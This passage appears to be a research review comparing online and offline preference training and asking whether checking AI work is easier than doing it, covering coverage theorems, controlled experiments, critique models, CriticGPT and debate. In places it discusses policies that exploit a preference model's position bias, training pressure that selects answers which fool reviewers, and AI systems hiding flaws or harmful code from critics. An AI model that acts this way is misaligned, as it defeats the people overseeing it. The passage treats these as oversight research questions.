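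Offline training can do without global coverage if the method is pessimistic. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs data covering only the policy that one hopes to match, a much weaker condition called single-policy coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a pessimistic method that also needs only single-policy coverage under a KL penalty, and proves that this dependence is unavoidable. Without pessimism, the guarantees are worse. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that fast-rate guarantees for the usual KL penalty either require coverage of all policies or include a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

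So DPO and similar methods require global coverage, but a better offline method could do without it. The drawback is that a pessimistic policy avoids answers the data doesn't cover, whether they are unsafe or excellent. This may be acceptable for a model that has to refuse dangerous requests, but it is a poor trade for a model that developers hope will write better programs than any in the data.

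### Choosing the data before training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the starting model. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (ICML 2026), Kim, Yun and colleagues ask how coverage changes when the policy being trained writes the answers it learns from. They study DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers, a labeller picks the better answer in each pair, and DPO updates the policy on the new comparisons.

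The theorem covers linear softmax policies, which multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by e to the power of a weighted sum of d known features. Training learns only the weights. The theorem assumes that the labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that some setting of the weights gives the ideal policy. Under these assumptions, a large enough first batch brings the policy near the ideal one. Its answers then cover the ideal policy better, so the next batch is more informative and brings the policy closer still. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

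Let C be the amount of data needed to overcome the starting model's poor coverage, ε the acceptable error, and R the largest allowed size of the weights. Any offline method, meaning one that learns only from the starting model's answers, needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Online training, which proceeds in rounds, needs about R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, that is a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 online, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors. Both approaches still need a first batch of about size C, since no method can learn about answers that the starting model almost never writes.

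Kim and colleagues also prove that a developer can compute a good source of training answers before training starts. They use G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to minimise the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. For instance, to learn how strongly raters favour length, one would compare very short answers with very long ones and skip pairs of similar length. The designed source does this for all d features at once. If half of each batch comes from this source and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage.

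This is encouraging for fixed datasets, but it does not show that a fixed dataset is enough. The designed half of the second batch can be ready in advance, but the other half comes from the policy that the first round produced, and someone has to label it. The labels in every round are also new. The theorem therefore explains why online training with fresh judgements beats offline training, but not why online training still has an advantage when the reward model is fixed.

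The assumptions also leave out most of the difficulties of collecting safety data. The design requires a list of the features that matter and a calculation for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the per-prompt calculation can be avoided. A language model's internal features change as it trains, and nobody has a list known to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. If deception depends on a feature missing from the list, the design will not choose comparisons that reveal it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the listed features can express the ideal policy.

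The theory also leaves out errors in the labels. Kim and colleagues assume an exact labeller, and note that otherwise the learned preferences converge to whatever the labeller prefers. In a related theorem, where the policy learns from a reward model's scores, more rounds or samples cannot bring the guaranteed error below the reward model's own error. In their summarization experiment, a reward model supplied the labels, and training in rounds kept improving over five rounds while offline DPO soon levelled off and then declined. The experiment shows that training in rounds learned the reward model's preferences faster, but does not show whether those preferences were right.

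### When a fixed dataset would be enough

None of these papers proves that a fixed dataset can make a model safe. One could infer this from their theorems if raters can label the relevant answers correctly, the failures that matter are foreseen and present in the data, and the deployed policy stays near the covered answers.

The need for correct labels comes from what the theorems measure. Their yardstick is r*, the score that raters' choices follow. Let v be a score for correctness, let J be a policy's average r* minus the KL penalty, and let V be the same with v in place of r*. If π̂ is the trained policy, π* the best policy by J and π_v the best by V, then

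$$V(\pi_v) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_v}|v - r^*| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|v - r^*|$$

The coverage theorems bound only the term in square brackets. The other two terms are the raters' average errors on the best policy's answers and on the trained policy's answers, and better coverage of those answers does not change their size.

Suppose the dataset in the three-answer example also includes C, and raters compare all three answers many times. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best solution when the data include every possible answer. If raters recognize that C is dangerous and choose A over it 99% of the time, the probability of C falls from 10% to about 0.2%. If C instead looks thorough and helpful, and raters choose it over A about 80% of the time, the single best solution is 50% A, 5% B and 45% C. This is the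 same C-heavy policy that was one of many fitting the data when C was missing, and full coverage with wrong labels has made it the only one.

An online KL penalty does not help either. The equivalence theorems imply that RLHF with a reward model that learned those labels perfectly would give the same 45%.

It is hard to collect all the failures the data must contain by sampling. If a model gives a certain unsafe answer once in 100,000 times, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, with two sampled answers each, has about an 82% chance of missing it. Developers can do better by writing prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, but they may still miss failures they didn't think to provoke.

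The data need not include every dangerous answer, because a model can generalize. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good answer that the data do not cover, but Song and colleagues prove that it can when answers share features. Suppose three equally likely answers contain none, half and all of some quality, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and raters compare only the first two. A model that has learned that the score rises in proportion to the quality will, with β at 1, raise the unseen third answer from 33% to about 67% and lower the other two. The developer wants this if the quality is politeness, but if it is technical detail in answers about chemistry, raters who reasonably preferred some detail to none have taught the model to favor the most detailed answer. The dataset therefore has to include the point at which more of a desirable quality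 becomes dangerous, which requires someone to know roughly where that point is.

Staying near the covered answers matters because each guarantee applies to a particular range of policies and prompts. Song and colleagues average over prompts from the same source as the training prompts. That average doesn't cover a user who finds an unusual way to ask for something dangerous, or a model that later training has changed. A developer can check how far the deployed policy has moved by sampling from it and measuring its KL divergence from the starting model, as HyPO does, without any labels. As in the one-in-a-million example, a low average can hide a large change in a rare answer, so this check is weakest for rare and serious failures.

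Teaching a model to decline known kinds of request probably comes closest to meeting all three conditions. People can recognize these requests and list many of them, and a model that already refuses some of the time does not have to change much. Training a model to do work beyond its raters' competence tends to violate all three at once. Raters mislabel answers, cannot foresee how the work will go wrong, and want a policy that can do much more than the starting model.

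Online training can help when the dataset doesn't cover a failure or the policy drifts, but it still needs a verifier that scores the new answers correctly. Raters who have ten minutes and never test large integers do not provide one.

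## Controlled comparisons of online and offline training

Online and offline training runs usually differ in much more than sampling. Developers use different algorithms and amounts of computing power, and often train the reward model on data that the offline run doesn't use. Two studies removed most of these differences and still found an online advantage, but reached different conclusions about its cause.

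### A golden model in place of raters

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a source of preference judgments that they could query as often as they liked. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on four public sets of human comparisons: one on summaries, two from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness, and one from Chat Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots. They then used the golden model to relabel every pair. It replaced the human raters for the rest of the experiment and also judged the results.

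Offline and online training both started from the relabelled pairs and used the same loss, IPO, a close relative of DPO. They differed only in where the answers came from. In offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the pairs. In online training, a second preference model of the same size first learned from the pairs. The policy then wrote two answers to each prompt as it trained, and this smaller model picked the better one. The golden model never labelled the new answers, so online training had no extra judgement to learn from.

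A policy that moves further from its starting model can look better just because it has trained harder. Tang and colleagues therefore saved each policy at many points in training and recorded its KL divergence from the starting model and its win rate against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. With both methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The comparison did not favour online training, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with several learning rates, penalties and training lengths but used a single online setting, which earlier work had tuned on summarization.

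The difference in peak win rate was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for Chat Arena and harmlessness. The harmlessness policies also needed fewer training steps. One possible reason is that a refusal is about as easy to write as to recognize, so a separate checker would add little, but the experiment did not test this.

### Replaying the online data

To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 pairs of answers that an online run had learned from (32 prompts per step for 4,000 steps), each labeled by the smaller preference model. An offline learner that receives these pairs in their original order repeats the online run almost exactly, because it starts from the same model and makes the same updates. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs, changing only their order and not the prompts, answers or labels.

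Offline training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the coverage explanation, that online samples help because they are more varied. Shuffling lowered the win rate only when the order was far from the original. Online training seems to help because the policy learns from answers it would give at that moment. Under a full shuffle, a policy in its first steps may learn from answers that the online policy wrote near the end of its training.

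Three results in the same study give coverage a larger role:

- On Chat Arena, training on the shuffled data came much closer to online training.
- Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the better answer and does not push the other one down. With it, the shuffled data matched online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached.
- With policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks that they tested. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly.

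Developers now train much larger policies than these, so coverage may explain more of the advantage in current models than it did in the main experiment. Even if it does, they would still need an online run to generate the data to shuffle for offline training.

Better answers in the fixed dataset did not help either. Tang and colleagues had the final online policies, which had high win rates, write pairs of answers, and labelled them with the same golden model that had labelled the original data. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model. Filling a fixed dataset with excellent answers from a stronger model may therefore help less than expected, at least with losses like DPO's that contrast one answer with another.

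### Ranking answers and writing them

DPO treats the policy as a scorer, so each policy can be tested on how well it ranks the recorded pairs. Tang and colleagues found that the separate preference model agreed with the golden model on roughly 70% to 90% of its training pairs, and offline policies on 60% to 70%. The online policies agreed on just below 50%, no better than chance, even though they wrote the best answers. Among the offline policies, those that ranked the pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better answers.

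The first of these figures supports the view that checking is easier to learn, because a separate model learned to rank answers better than a policy of the same size. But Tang and colleagues point out that their preference model reads both answers together, while a policy rates each one alone. They suggest repeating the test with a reward model that scores one answer at a time, as Swamy and colleagues' models do.

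The equivalence theorems assume that training finds the best solution, but the trained policies, online and offline, were probably all far from it. A policy that was best for the golden model's preferences would rank its own answers almost perfectly, and none of these policies ranked its own answers significantly better than chance.

### The same optimizer for both routes

Swamy and colleagues used DPO as the optimizer for both online and offline training. They trained open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. Each reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one extra layer to produce a score, and learned from the same human comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of every post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom summaries. The policy wrote these summaries once per round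 rather than continuously, so this is a mild form of online training. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts.

Online training clearly outperformed offline training with the same number of training steps, and a second pass of offline DPO did not make up the difference. When Swamy and colleagues started from a policy already trained with offline DPO, a round of online training improved it further without any new human labels. To check whether this result was specific to GPT-4o, they also calculated the objective that both methods share, which combines fit to the human choices with closeness to the starting model, and found that online training improved it too.

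Online training had a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher than offline training, whether both learned from a small part of the roughly 93,000 comparisons or from all of them. Under the simple-checker hypothesis, online training needs fewer examples, so the gap should disappear once there is enough data. Swamy and colleagues take the steady gap to mean that a summarization policy would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains. That is possible, but the result does not favour their explanation, because we would also expect a steady gap if the benefit came from sampling and did not depend on the amount of data.

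Other measurements support the explanation more directly. Swamy and colleagues compared how well three scorers predicted human choices held back from training: a reward model that gives the whole answer one score, a policy whose token probabilities are combined into a score, and a policy trained with DPO. The reward model did best and the DPO policy worst. The order was the same in best-of-N selection, where the scorer picks one of N answers written by a policy, once N was large enough. Because policies wrote these answers, the result also shows that reward models generalize better to answers outside the human dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that finding but do not regard it as a root cause, because the reward models already did better on answers like those in the training data.

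They also varied the size of the reward model. In best-of-N selection, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. So for this task, a small model can represent most of what makes GPT-4o prefer one summary to another. But the test measures only selection among a limited number of answers, and a small reward model might still fail when a policy trains against its scores for thousands of steps.

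One result from Swamy and colleagues fits the simple-checker hypothesis poorly. The human comparisons contain summaries from many different models, so they built a narrower dataset in which the starting policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training from the starting policy then only roughly matched offline DPO, probably because the offline data already consisted of the policy's own summaries. If the reward model's simplicity were the whole explanation, online training should have kept its advantage. Part of the gain in the main experiment may therefore come from replacing other models' summaries with the policy's own, as Tang and colleagues would expect. A further round of online training starting from the offline policy still helped, which the narrow dataset alone does not explain.

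### Two tasks with no online advantage

Swamy and colleagues predicted that online training would have no advantage if checking an output were no easier than producing one, and they tested this prediction in two ways.

In the first comparison, the policy had to summarize each post in two words, with at most 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, picked the winners and judged the outcome. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. This result fits the hypothesis, but coverage could also explain it, since a fixed dataset can include a larger share of the plausible answers when they are only two words long. The sampling method may also have contributed. The policy generated its 25 candidates at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words almost every time. Many of the candidates were probably identical, leaving the reward model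 few distinct options to choose from.

In the second test, Swamy and colleagues made the scoring rule more complicated by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Online training did not improve on the offline policy, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly. They explain that a checker for this rule would have to store the reference summary for each post, and a policy that knew the reference could copy it.

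A less favourable reading of this result is that the reward model may have learned the rule poorly, because its input included the post and the candidate but never the reference. A poor reward model would give online training no advantage, however complicated the policy was. This reading is more interesting for the question of rater competence, because the training labels were exactly right by the chosen standard but the reward model had no access to the reference they were based on. Online training might fail to help in the same way when raters judge a program by something that appears nowhere in its text.

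### What causes the advantage

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is itself the important factor. Swamy and colleagues object that this explains nothing until someone says how the sampling helps, since the new answers get their labels from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

The two studies also disagree less than they seem to about whether ranking accuracy predicts answer quality. Tang and colleagues found that a policy's accuracy at ranking pairs told them little about the quality of the answers it wrote. Swamy and colleagues found that better ranking on held-out pairs was associated with better results, but they used the scorer to choose among answers that a policy had already written. A model can rank answers well without writing good ones, and online training needs both a scorer that ranks well and a policy that writes well.

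*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) supports Swamy and colleagues on the importance of the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Pythia policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a golden reward model built on Mistral 7B as both labeller and judge. In each of three online rounds, the policy wrote answers, a learned preference model labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on the labelled answers. This beat offline DPO at both policy sizes. Starting from the same checkpoint, the separate preference model also matched the golden model's probabilities more closely than the DPO policy did, and it judged newly written answers more accurately.

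Zhang and colleagues then kept the preference model but dropped the sampling. Their method, DP3O, uses the model to estimate how likely each recorded choice was, and trains the policy on a mixture of that estimate and the original label. Suppose a rater picked answer A over answer B, and the preference model, trained on thousands of other pairs, estimates that raters would pick A 60% of the time. With β at 1, matching that estimate means raising A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 1.5. Ordinary DPO uses only the recorded choice, so its loss keeps falling as that factor grows. In their evaluations, DP3O did about as well as the three-round online method and took about 42% less training time.

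If this holds up, a developer who trains a reward model first can get much of the online advantage offline, and sampling matters less than Tang and colleagues believe. The shuffled data suggests otherwise, because a preference model had labelled those answers too and offline training still gained little. The studies differ in their models, losses and form of labels, and nobody has yet worked out which difference explains the conflicting results. Most of the evidence also comes from policies with 770 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

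### When the policy's own answers help less

In Tang's experiments and most of Swamy's, training on the policy's own answers worked better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that this depends on the model. They trained three open models with DPO for up to two rounds. In each round, the data was either a fixed public set of answers or pairs the model had just written. The reward model PairRM labelled both kinds. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark, corrected for answer length.

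| Training data | Llama-3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from the fixed set. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from the fixed set, and Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own answers. After one round on the fixed data, Zephyr, like Llama-3, learned far more from its own answers.

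Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. A model that has had little preference training needs varied examples, which its own answers do not supply. Once it has learned the preferences, it needs answers close to the best it can produce. Llama-3 Instruct had been through preference training before release, while the Zephyr checkpoint had only learned to imitate example answers. Their explanation is consistent with the coverage theory, in which no method can learn much about answers that the starting model rarely gives.

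The study shows which answers are worth labelling when a labeller is always available. It does not measure the online advantage as Tang and colleagues do, because PairRM, an external labeller, judged every new answer, giving the online runs new judgements beyond those in a fixed set of comparisons. The scores also mix quality with habits that the judge may reward. Zephyr's average answer more than tripled in length over the two rounds of the best sequence, and the benchmark's length correction may not remove the whole effect.

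In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) test how much reinforcement learning adds after a model has learned to imitate correct answers. They built 1,877 synthetic tasks that involve diagnosing failed GPU training runs. A program grades each diagnosis and gives partial credit. Their 3-billion-parameter model initially scored 0.309 out of 1 on the hard tasks. Imitating 1,200 correct answers raised the score to 0.828, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 0.830, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. On task types chosen in advance, reinforcement learning after imitation added 0.22 points on a 100-point scale for the hard tasks and 0.33 points for tasks with unfamiliar wording. Only the second gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. Reinforcement learning without imitation reached only 0.325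 on the hard tasks.

Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that the model's mistakes after imitation were so consistent that their algorithm, GRPO, had little to learn from. GRPO samples eight answers to a task and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. If all eight miss the same part of the problem and score 0.75, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from the group. After imitation, the model gave three answers with identical scores on 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not mastered, so a group would seldom contain a better answer to reinforce. They did not test the hypothesis on tasks with more varied errors.

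The study has severe limits, which the paper acknowledges. It used one small model, one random seed, 60 training steps, and demonstrations that were correct by construction. It also compares online training with training on correct answers, which give the policy much more information than preferences between two answers. Its practical lesson applies where people can write many correct answers, which nobody can do for work that raters cannot even judge.

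Swamy and colleagues predicted a growing online advantage for long research tasks, but the 8-billion-parameter agent in *OffSeeker* learned such tasks entirely offline. It first imitated 33,000 records of successful research by stronger proprietary models, then trained with DPO on pairs of its own attempts. DPO raised its score on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The final agent is competitive with several that used online reinforcement learning, including some with 32 billion parameters.

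*OffSeeker* compares finished systems, so differences in data and model could account for any of the rankings. Its table of scores also supports its claim that online training is "not all you need" less strongly than the headline suggests. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained online, beats the offline agent on three of the six benchmarks. The closest the table comes to a controlled test is its scores for another agent, WebSailor-v2, before and after reinforcement learning. These rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and from 24.4 to 35.3 on the English version. For a third agent, DeepDive, the same step changed little. Offline training can clearly produce a capable research agent, but these figures do not show that it gets as much out of the same data as online training does.

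The better-supported reason to train offline here is that online training is expensive and slow. *OffSeeker* reports that 50 steps of online training cost about $350 in web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

### Labels and judges that agree

In each of these designs, the labels come from the judge itself or something close to it, and none of the designs was meant to test bad judgement.

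| Study | Source of the training labels | Judge of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Golden model | The same golden model |
| Swamy and colleagues, main test | Human raters | GPT-4o |
| Swamy and colleagues, two-word summaries | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Swamy and colleagues, ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L |
| Zhang and colleagues | Golden reward model | The same golden model |
| Sun and colleagues | PairRM | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
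| Sagtani and Garg | Correct answers and a grading program | The same program |
| *OffSeeker* | A strong language model | Language model with reference answers |

Even when the labeller and the judge are different, they look for similar things. A person and GPT-4o can both read a forum post and see whether a short summary leaves something out. The golden models were trained on human choices, so they learned any mistake that the original raters shared, and a policy that learned the same mistake would have scored higher for making it.

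The small preference model that labelled the online answers in Tang's design was an imperfect judge. It agreed with the golden model less and less as the policy moved away from the original data, and Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why the win rate eventually fell. They also found that online training easily exploited the preference model's leftover bias towards whichever answer came first, which they removed by having the model compare each pair in both orders. Online training still did better than offline training despite these errors. This is evidence that online training tolerates a reward model that has learned good labels imperfectly, but not that it tolerates one that has learned bad labels well.

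The earlier example of raters who reward only polish shows how much the choice of judge matters. In that example, the online policy's answers are polished 83% of the time and the offline policy's 60%. Suppose a judge that shares the raters' taste compares one answer from each policy and splits ties evenly. The online policy wins about 62% of the comparisons, a lead similar in size to the one Swamy and colleagues measured. It would win only about 45% with a judge that checks for correctness.

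## Arguments and measurements on whether checking is easier than doing

The verification explanation of the online advantage is that scoring answers is easier to learn than writing them. This can be true even when the raters reward only polish. A separate question is whether people can recognize good answers that they could not have written. A specialist may see that a proof is sound, yet a small reward model may fail to learn from her verdicts how to judge proofs. Researchers in AI safety have argued mostly about what people can recognize, because people will have to supervise models that do better work than they can.

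### Leike's case

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that judging work is easier than doing it in most fields, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, and his plan depends on this claim because AI systems would produce most of the research and people would judge it. He notes that most computer scientists believe some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Where buyers cannot judge quality, as with nutritional supplements, Leike notes that poor products often flood the market.

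His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The two committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Each committee would still reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also does not show that the accepted papers were right. The student raters, for example, agreed with each other more than with the tests. Leike claims only that the figures support his principle for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

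Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Answers designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. If reviewers suspect an AI system has hidden something harmful in its code, they cannot safely run the code to find out, and he concedes that rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

### Halting programs and piles of sand

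John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the argument from computer science concerns problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The widely held belief about NP therefore shows only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy to begin with.

Wentworth argues that checking can be harder than doing, using the example of a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, for instance one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

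Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, replies that the example compares one easy case of producing with every possible case of verifying. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, you would need precise instruments to verify a pile of 6.000001 inches, but you can ask for a taller one. In the same way, a reviewer who wants a program that halts can send back any program that does not obviously halt. Someone who delegates work has to verify only the answer they receive, and they can insist on one that is easy to verify.

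Another reply is mathematical. For yes-or-no questions, the best way of checking is never harder than the best way of solving, because a checker who may choose any method can ignore the submitted answer and solve the problem. This does not help a rater who cannot solve the problem.

Christiano's reply seems right about a single request, but training repeats the request thousands of times. Wentworth's concern is that this pressure selects for answers that fool the reviewer, and that sending answers back only adds pressure to look right. Whether this does harm depends on which answers the reviewer accepts. Suppose the reviewer accepts only programs that look obviously sound. If 90% of a policy's programs are sound and 20% of those are accepted, while 5% of the flawed ones are accepted, then fewer than 3% of accepted programs are flawed, and training towards acceptance improves the policy. Training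 stops improving the policy if it learns to write convincing flawed programs faster than it learns to write obviously sound ones. The halting example can't show which happens, because it doesn't include a policy that learns.

Christiano adds that a reviewer need not find every flaw alone. A flaw can be hidden anywhere in a program, so the reviewer has to search all of it, but confirming a flaw that somebody else points out is usually quick. He cites a contest for writing innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that lay people could easily recognize the tricks once they were explained. Wentworth answers that people would seldom notice when an explanation had failed, so not having seen such failures proves little. He also says that juries often cannot tell which lawyer has the better argument. Christiano's position is stronger for software, because a person who claims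 to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Wentworth's jury example is closer to work where claims cannot be demonstrated in this way.

### Is alignment research easy to judge?

The same disagreement arose in comments on Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected that training a model to propose safety strategies that look promising to reviewers also rewards strategies that fool them. Christiano was unsure how serious this would be. He argued that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognizing a good idea is far easier than having one, even without formal proofs. In some other fields, he said, everything depends on complicated judgements and checking offers little advantage. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle and said that its branches differ.

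Wentworth thinks the difference is predictable. He argues that checking is easy in fields with precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment research does not yet have such definitions. Christiano answers that people also recognize a good definition more easily than they find one.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) further argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. This argument overlooks how people come to believe one another. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* suggests that reviewers may judge proposals more reliably when they come from people trying to solve the problem than from a model trying to get the highest score. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, describes the missing element as evaluation of the process.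 We often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, and we use it along with our assessment of the work itself. That evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so we have to rely more on assessing the work.

Carlsmith also divides the field by how research can be evaluated, which is more useful than giving the whole field a single place on Christiano's scale. He is optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or with formal methods, because science has a good record of evaluating such work. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. A reward model trained on experts' verdicts about conceptual work would learn what experts approve of, with little to tie that approval to correctness.

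### What a model can recognize and what it can explain

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize what a passage says on a given topic, judge whether a summary has flaws, and write critiques describing flaws. One model learned all of these tasks, so differences in performance between them show how well it can do each with the same knowledge.

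To compare the jobs on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of the answers that each could produce:

- **G (generator):** the average quality of one answer from the model.
- **D (discriminator):** the quality when the model writes two answers and its own judgement of flaws picks the better one.
- **C (critique):** the quality when the model writes two answers and critiques of them, and the choice depends on how severe a person finds the valid critiques.

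The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. In 48% of pairs, one answer is right and the other wrong. If the discriminator picks the right one in 80% of those pairs, about 74% of the chosen answers are correct. If critiques lead to the right one in 65% of those pairs, about 67% are correct. The GD gap is then about 14 points, and the GC and CD gaps are about 7 points each.

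For training, D is roughly what a reward model could use and C is what a human rater could use, since a person benefits from the model's knowledge only if the model can put it into words. A positive CD gap means the model can detect flaws that it cannot or does not explain.

Saunders and colleagues found positive GD and GC gaps wherever the models could do the task at all, so these models could recognize better answers than they typically wrote. This held for summaries and for four synthetic tasks with known answers, such as adding six-digit numbers. The synthetic results are firmer evidence because the summary results used labelers' ratings as the ground truth, which they warn breaks down if labelers miss flaws systematically. A discriminator that had learned the labelers' blind spots would show a larger gap.

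The CD gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, and negative for addition and a reading test. On summaries, it stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticize, but they did not become better at explaining what they could already detect. Leike called the gap surprisingly small but worried that it did not shrink with model size.

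### Reviewers with an assistant

In a separate experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries. Labelers who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. The most informative summaries were ones that people had written to be misleading, each with a known flaw. Labelers working alone found that flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time. The people who wrote these summaries judged valid 73% of the critiques from labelers working alone and 71% of those from labelers with help, so the labelers were not simply accepting whatever the model offered.

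Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws on a task that takes a person about ten minutes or less. Saunders and colleagues say that a task this easy leaves little room to show the value of help. The experiment also doesn't show whether help works as well on tasks beyond the labelers' ability.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of programs. Most of its training data came from contractors who planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. With these descriptions, raters knew which bug to look for when they compared critiques, and they agreed with each other more often than when they had no description.

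Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed the code, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up. The model still caught substantially more of the planted bugs, and on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors had too little time and competence, although they had far more of both than the students, who had ten minutes.

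The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. This supports Christiano's claim that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it, at least for bugs that people insert deliberately. A policy that learns to hide flaws from a critic might produce different kinds.

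### Debate before a weaker judge

In these studies a person made the final judgement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead used a weaker language model as the judge, so they could choose how far it lagged behind the stronger model. The stronger model answers a question and argues for its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic and says whether it agrees and why. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge hears only the model that gave the answer. In both setups, the judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

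They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked the claims itself, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
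| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% |

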